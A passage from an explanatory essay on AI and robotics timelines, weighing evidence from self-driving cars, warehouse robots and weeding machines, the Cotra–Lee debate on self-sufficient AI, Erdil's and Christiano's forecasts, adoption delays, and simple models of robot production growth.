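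The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots with touch sensors. When he wrote, Figure was relying on video alone. It has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips and cameras in their palms, and has shown them picking out single pills and pushing exact volumes from a syringe. This supports his view that touch matters but weakens his claim that nobody could supply enough of it soon. However, the evidence is only a company demonstration, without the trial counts that Figure gave for Helix 2.5. Amazon's Vulcan robots also sense force, and their performance has been measured, but they have no fingers.

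Brooks had also pointed to his colleague Benjie Holson's "humanoid Olympics", a list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. One was hanging up a shirt with a sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported in a post on the "Robot Olympics" that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. That counts against the idea that such tasks need a decade of research. However, Brooks's claim is about a robot that can do everything a worker's hands do, and fine-tuning for chosen tasks doesn't produce one.

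The 30-home test is weaker evidence about dexterity than it seems. Holson had already explained that robots can fold towels without a sense of touch, because a simple pinch is enough and errors of one to three centimetres don't matter. Figure's rule for towel corners allowed an error of an inch (2.5 centimetres), which is within that range.

Brooks's case is therefore strongest for work that people do partly by feel, and weakest for work that a gripper or suction cup can do. City News Service reports a similar difference between tasks in car-parts factories, where humanoids already load machines but are not expected to assemble wiring for at least another eight years.

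## What does this progress say about when AI will be able to do most human work?

Progress in driving, warehouse work and weeding makes it more likely that machines will learn other physical jobs, but it is weak evidence about when they will. Forecasters disagree mainly about how soon AI will speed up its own development and how quickly robots will improve after that. Their dates also differ because only some forecasts count physical jobs.

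### The argument for shorter timelines

Experts once doubted that computers could drive, because driving needs judgement that nobody can write down as rules. Machines then learned to drive from data, and learned to recognise weeds in much the same way. People who think machines can't do plumbing or care work often give the same reason, so on this argument their doubts deserve little weight.

Cotra and Lee debated this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects AI to progress in physical work as it did in mental work, with specialised machines first and general-purpose robots later. Early AI took on mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, with a special method for each. Later, developers trained models on a very wide range of material, and the models learned to write code, hold conversations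 and answer history questions at about the same time.

The three machines belong to the specialised phase. Cotra pointed out that a self-driving car faces many different situations but can only drive. Such machines fit her account, but they would look the same if the general phase never came. The robots that now do housework in unfamiliar homes, though they often fail, are more direct evidence for her view.

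The argument also removes only one reason for doubt, which is that nobody could write rules for recognising a car or a thistle. Training on labelled images solved that problem. A robot that wires a house also needs good hands and training data that hardly anyone has collected. Someone who doubts for these reasons that robots will soon wire houses is not repeating the old mistake about driving.

### How much three successes should change a forecast

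Driving, warehouse work and weeding are examples picked from tasks that machines have already learned. A different list could include helping people at home, caring for elderly people and wiring houses. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and Cotra's opponent in the debate, added mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them.

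Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on one view ÷ its probability on the other).

Suppose a person gives even odds to a "fast" view, on which AI will do most work soon, and a "slow" view, on which it will take decades. The person then observes something that had a probability of 0.6 on the fast view and 0.4 on the slow one. The new odds are

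1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5,

so belief in the fast view rises only from 50% to 60%. Someone who started at 20% would move to 27%. A ratio like this seems reasonable for Waymo's service in 14 cities, because many people who expect slow progress overall could also have expected driverless taxis by 2026. Evidence of the same strength on the other side, such as repeated failures in construction zones, would bring the person back to 50%.

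Selection can weaken the evidence a great deal. Imagine 20 jobs that people once thought were hard for machines. On the fast view each has a 30% chance of being automated by now, and on the slow view 10%, independently of the others. If someone drew three jobs at random and all three turned out to be automated, the evidence would favour the fast view by

0.3³ ÷ 0.1³ = 27 to 1,

and belief would jump from 50% to 96%. But suppose an enthusiast searched all 20 jobs and then named three successes. The listener learns only that there were at least three to find. That has a probability of 96% on the fast view and 32% on the slow one, so the ratio is 3 to 1 and belief rises to 75%.

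Even this overstates the evidence, because the successes are not independent. Driving and weeding both became possible once neural networks could recognise objects, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one success would be.

Sceptics can pick their examples too, for instance by citing only robots that disappointed. A list of examples fixed in advance avoids this problem. The 2016 survey of AI researchers is the closest thing to such a list, and its results up to January 2022 don't support the idea that machines were beating expectations across the board.

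### The argument for longer timelines

Driving looked nearly solved long before anyone could buy a driverless ride. Lee thinks other physical work will follow the same pattern, because companies have to make machines reliable, build factories and win approval from regulators. His other example is Starship, whose small robots deliver food along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them at George Mason University six years earlier, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

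Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits. Fear of accidents is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a slow, light robot can do little harm.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that Moravec's paradox would slow AI down in office work too. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He inferred that AI's advantage shrinks on work that human brains do well, so AI would need at least as much computing power as people's brains to automate all the work those people can do remotely.

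Erdil assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so they matched

4 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 4 million brains.

If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the world's computing power in 20 years will be about ten times that of all human brains. His median forecast for automating remote work was also 20 years, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten.

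The figure for the brain is a weak point. Moravec's estimate was a hundred times lower, which would mean the chips of 2024 already matched 400 million brains. Erdil also expected the AI industry's revenue growth to slow, but Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. He has also moved his own forecast earlier. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for "full automation" as 2040. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, whereas researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of laundry folding by 2033.

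### Is driving a fair guide to other work?

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, argued in 2023 that driving could well be harder for AI than engineering or science, because evolution has made humans excellent at seeing and reacting. He was replying to people who treat driving as an easy problem that AI should solve long before the other two.

He also thought driving depends more than most work on never failing. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and a good driver is mainly one who avoids serious mistakes in the rare difficult ones. In many other jobs, exceptional moments are more often opportunities than dangers. A driver also has to make a long series of quick decisions without checking them first, while a software engineer can think about code, test it and correct it before anyone uses it.

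Events in November 2026 fit his argument well. Driverless cars drove into lanes marked off with cones that month, and California's ban on driverless Waymos on its freeways took effect on 11 November. Nine days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

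However, mathematics is an extreme case. A computer can check every step of a proof, and a failed attempt uses up only time and computing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily verified answers and what it achieves on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The evidence therefore supports Christiano's argument well for work that people or computers can check easily, but less well for the rest of science.

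This evidence is also less encouraging for anyone hoping for robots in physical jobs. Care work is more like driving than programming, because a robot that helps a frail person out of bed must not drop her. A robot that stows parcels can make some mistakes without hurting anyone, but companies have automated that work slowly too, because handling parcels is difficult.

Christiano's general lesson from driving was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest. The experience made him somewhat more cautious about AI as a whole. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically useful as cheap simulations of any human expert.

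Christiano has since become far less cautious in his forecasts. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was to expect slower progress. He was too optimistic about self-driving taxis and then, by his own account, too pessimistic about AI in general, which is a reason not to use one to predict the other.

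### Separate dates for office work and physical work

AI may be able to do nearly all office work years before robots can do most physical work. Separate timelines for the two would make the evidence from driving easier to reconcile with the evidence from mathematics. METR estimates that Tesla's driving software improved several times more slowly than AI that writes code, which also suggests that the timelines differ.

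Many forecasts already make this distinction, though their headlines can obscure it. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the latest forecasts, separates the time until AI has certain abilities from the time until it has some effect in the physical world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They describe such an AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. The first description alone could lead readers to expect robots that can do an electrician's job by 2028.

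Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Cotra and Lee debated a much stricter milestone that Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which would run and expand its own mines, power plants and chip factories without any human labour.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Physical jobs included? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
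| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | Even chance by 2034 |
| Erdil in 2025 | All remote work | No | Even chance by about 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Every occupation | Yes | Even chance by 2116 |
| Cotra | Sustain and expand itself without people | Yes, all those that AI depends on | More likely than not by 2036 |
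| Lee | The same | Yes, all those that AI depends on | Even chance by about 2076 |

Definitions do not explain all the differences between forecasts. Cotra and Lee used the same definition, but their dates were 40 years apart. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two questions that both include physical work, so small changes in wording can affect forecasts as much as robots do.

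It also matters whether a forecast refers to "most" work or "nearly all" of it. Erdil used an estimate that jobs people can do from home earn 46% of American wages. If AI could do every one of those jobs and nothing else, it would still not be able to do most American work, measured by pay. To reach 50%, it would also need to do physical and other on-site jobs worth

(50 − 46) ÷ 54 = 7%

of the remaining wages. To reach 90%, it would need to do 81% of them. Driving and warehouse work could go a long way towards the first figure but not towards the second. Two people who agree completely about robots could therefore give dates many years apart.

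### When could AI do without people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will probably arrive within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never doing so. They disagreed mainly about what holds humanoid robots back.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back mostly by their software, as self-driving cars were. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, or perhaps tens of thousands, so better software could make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Their hands have far less feeling and control than human hands. They also use too much energy and wear out too quickly, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. He compared the problem to building a mechanical bird, because aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can yet build a machine that flies as efficiently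 as a bird and lands on a branch.

The evidence from the three machines is mixed on this point. A Waymo is an ordinary car with extra sensors and computers, and software held it back longest, as Cotra says. Amazon's stowing robot needed new hardware as well. Lee's case is stronger for jobs that involve more handling of objects.

The two could agree more easily on an intermediate stage, in which AI might make all the decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions and do the remaining physical work. Lee thought this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse. Skilled workers' knowledge would then become less valuable long before robots could replace their physical labor.

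Cotra suggested that AI could come to need only thousands of people, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions was more realistic, because the remaining work would be spread across many places. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone on site. If robots did 99% of the work of a billion people, the other 1% would still keep ten million busy. Waymo has the same problem on a small scale when it has to send someone to close a car door.

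Lee also raised the problem of tacit knowledge. If every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this know-how because that would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by experiment. Self-driving cars and weeding machines support her first point, since their networks learned skills that nobody could explain. But those networks needed many examples, and a repair done once a year at one factory provides very few.

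### How much will slow adoption delay automation?

AI may be able to do a job long before people use it for that job. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, their main example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

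*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by two of the same researchers, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that in safety-critical fields its use lags decades behind invention. One of the two, Arvind Narayanan, wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made an exception to his general outlook for a break in the trend, such as AI beginning to improve itself rapidly.

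Astral Codex Ten gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. By comparison, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of people holding back a useful technology. That is true of some opposition, but not of California's freeway ban, which followed repeated failures in construction zones. People can easily mistake slow adoption caused by unfinished engineering for institutional resistance.

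Weeding is a clearer example of slow adoption. See & Spray sells well but still covers only a small share of American cropland. Farmers presumably keep a sprayer for years before replacing it, so adoption would take time even without objections from regulators, and better AI would not shorten the life of the sprayers they already own.

### Could AI researchers speed up robotics?

The main challenge to all these reasons for delay comes from people who expect AI to take over AI research. Lifland and colleagues think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

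Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most optimistic of them had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

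They were already changing their dates before that. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes are based mainly on evidence from software and AI research, and little on progress in driving or warehouse robots.

Research of this kind could still help robots a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, told Patel that AI's need for enormous amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerated. If a robot could learn a job from a few examples, as a person does, the shortage of robot data would no longer matter much. Erdil told Patel that he sees only a 10% to 20% chance of the runaway software improvement Kokotajlo expects happening in the next three years. He thinks progress will still depend on computing power and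 real-world data.

Robotics depends on the real world more than most research does, and this limits how much faster thinking can help. Let h be the share of development time that goes on physical work, such as building parts and running trials, and let AI do the rest s times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If half of the time spent developing robots goes to physical work and AI does the other half ten times faster, development speeds up only 1.8 times. If good simulators cut the physical share to a tenth, development speeds up more than five times. Simulation already works well for walking but much less well for handling objects, so AI might transform some parts of robotics years before others.

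### How fast could robot production grow?

Once the software is good enough, someone still has to build the robots. Cotra asked Lee whether, if factories made 1,000 fully capable robots one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after, he would extrapolate the trend as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that growth in manufacturing becomes quite predictable once it has started.

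If factories make P robots in the first year and multiply their output by g every year, the total after n years is

P × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1).

The table starts from 10,000 humanoids a year, a figure that Cotra used for current production, and assumes that none wear out.

| Growth in yearly output | Years to build 10 million | Years to build 100 million | Years to build a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
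| Rises by half | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| Doubles | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Quadruples | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Lee expected that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, which fits yearly doubling. Cotra thinks AI would need millions of bodies to sustain itself, and yearly doubling would produce ten million in ten years. Their views on the speed of manufacturing are therefore similar. They disagree about whether the years of doubling have begun, because Lee doesn't regard today's humanoids as working prototypes of what is needed.

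Recent growth rates give some idea of which row is realistic. Waymo's recalls covered 46% more cars in November 2026 than 11 months earlier, and Amazon expected to more than double its number of robot arms during 2026. Quadrupling every year for most of a decade would be much faster than either. But companies would have far more reason to invest if a robot could do almost any job.

Durability matters as well. To keep a fleet at a constant size, factories must build

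robots needed each year = size of the fleet ÷ working life in years.

Keeping ten million robots at work takes a million new ones a year if each lasts ten years. Lee imagined a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If nobody could repair such robots, keeping ten million at work would take 520 million new ones a year. If output doubled every year, it would reach a million after about seven years and 520 million after about 16.

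Employers may not want that many humanoids anyway. Lee expects cheaper, specialised machines to do most of the work at each site, while a person carries parts to them, unloads them and repairs them. The three machines fit this pattern so far. If it continues, robots could take over a large share of physical work while nearly every mine, farm and warehouse still employs at least one person.
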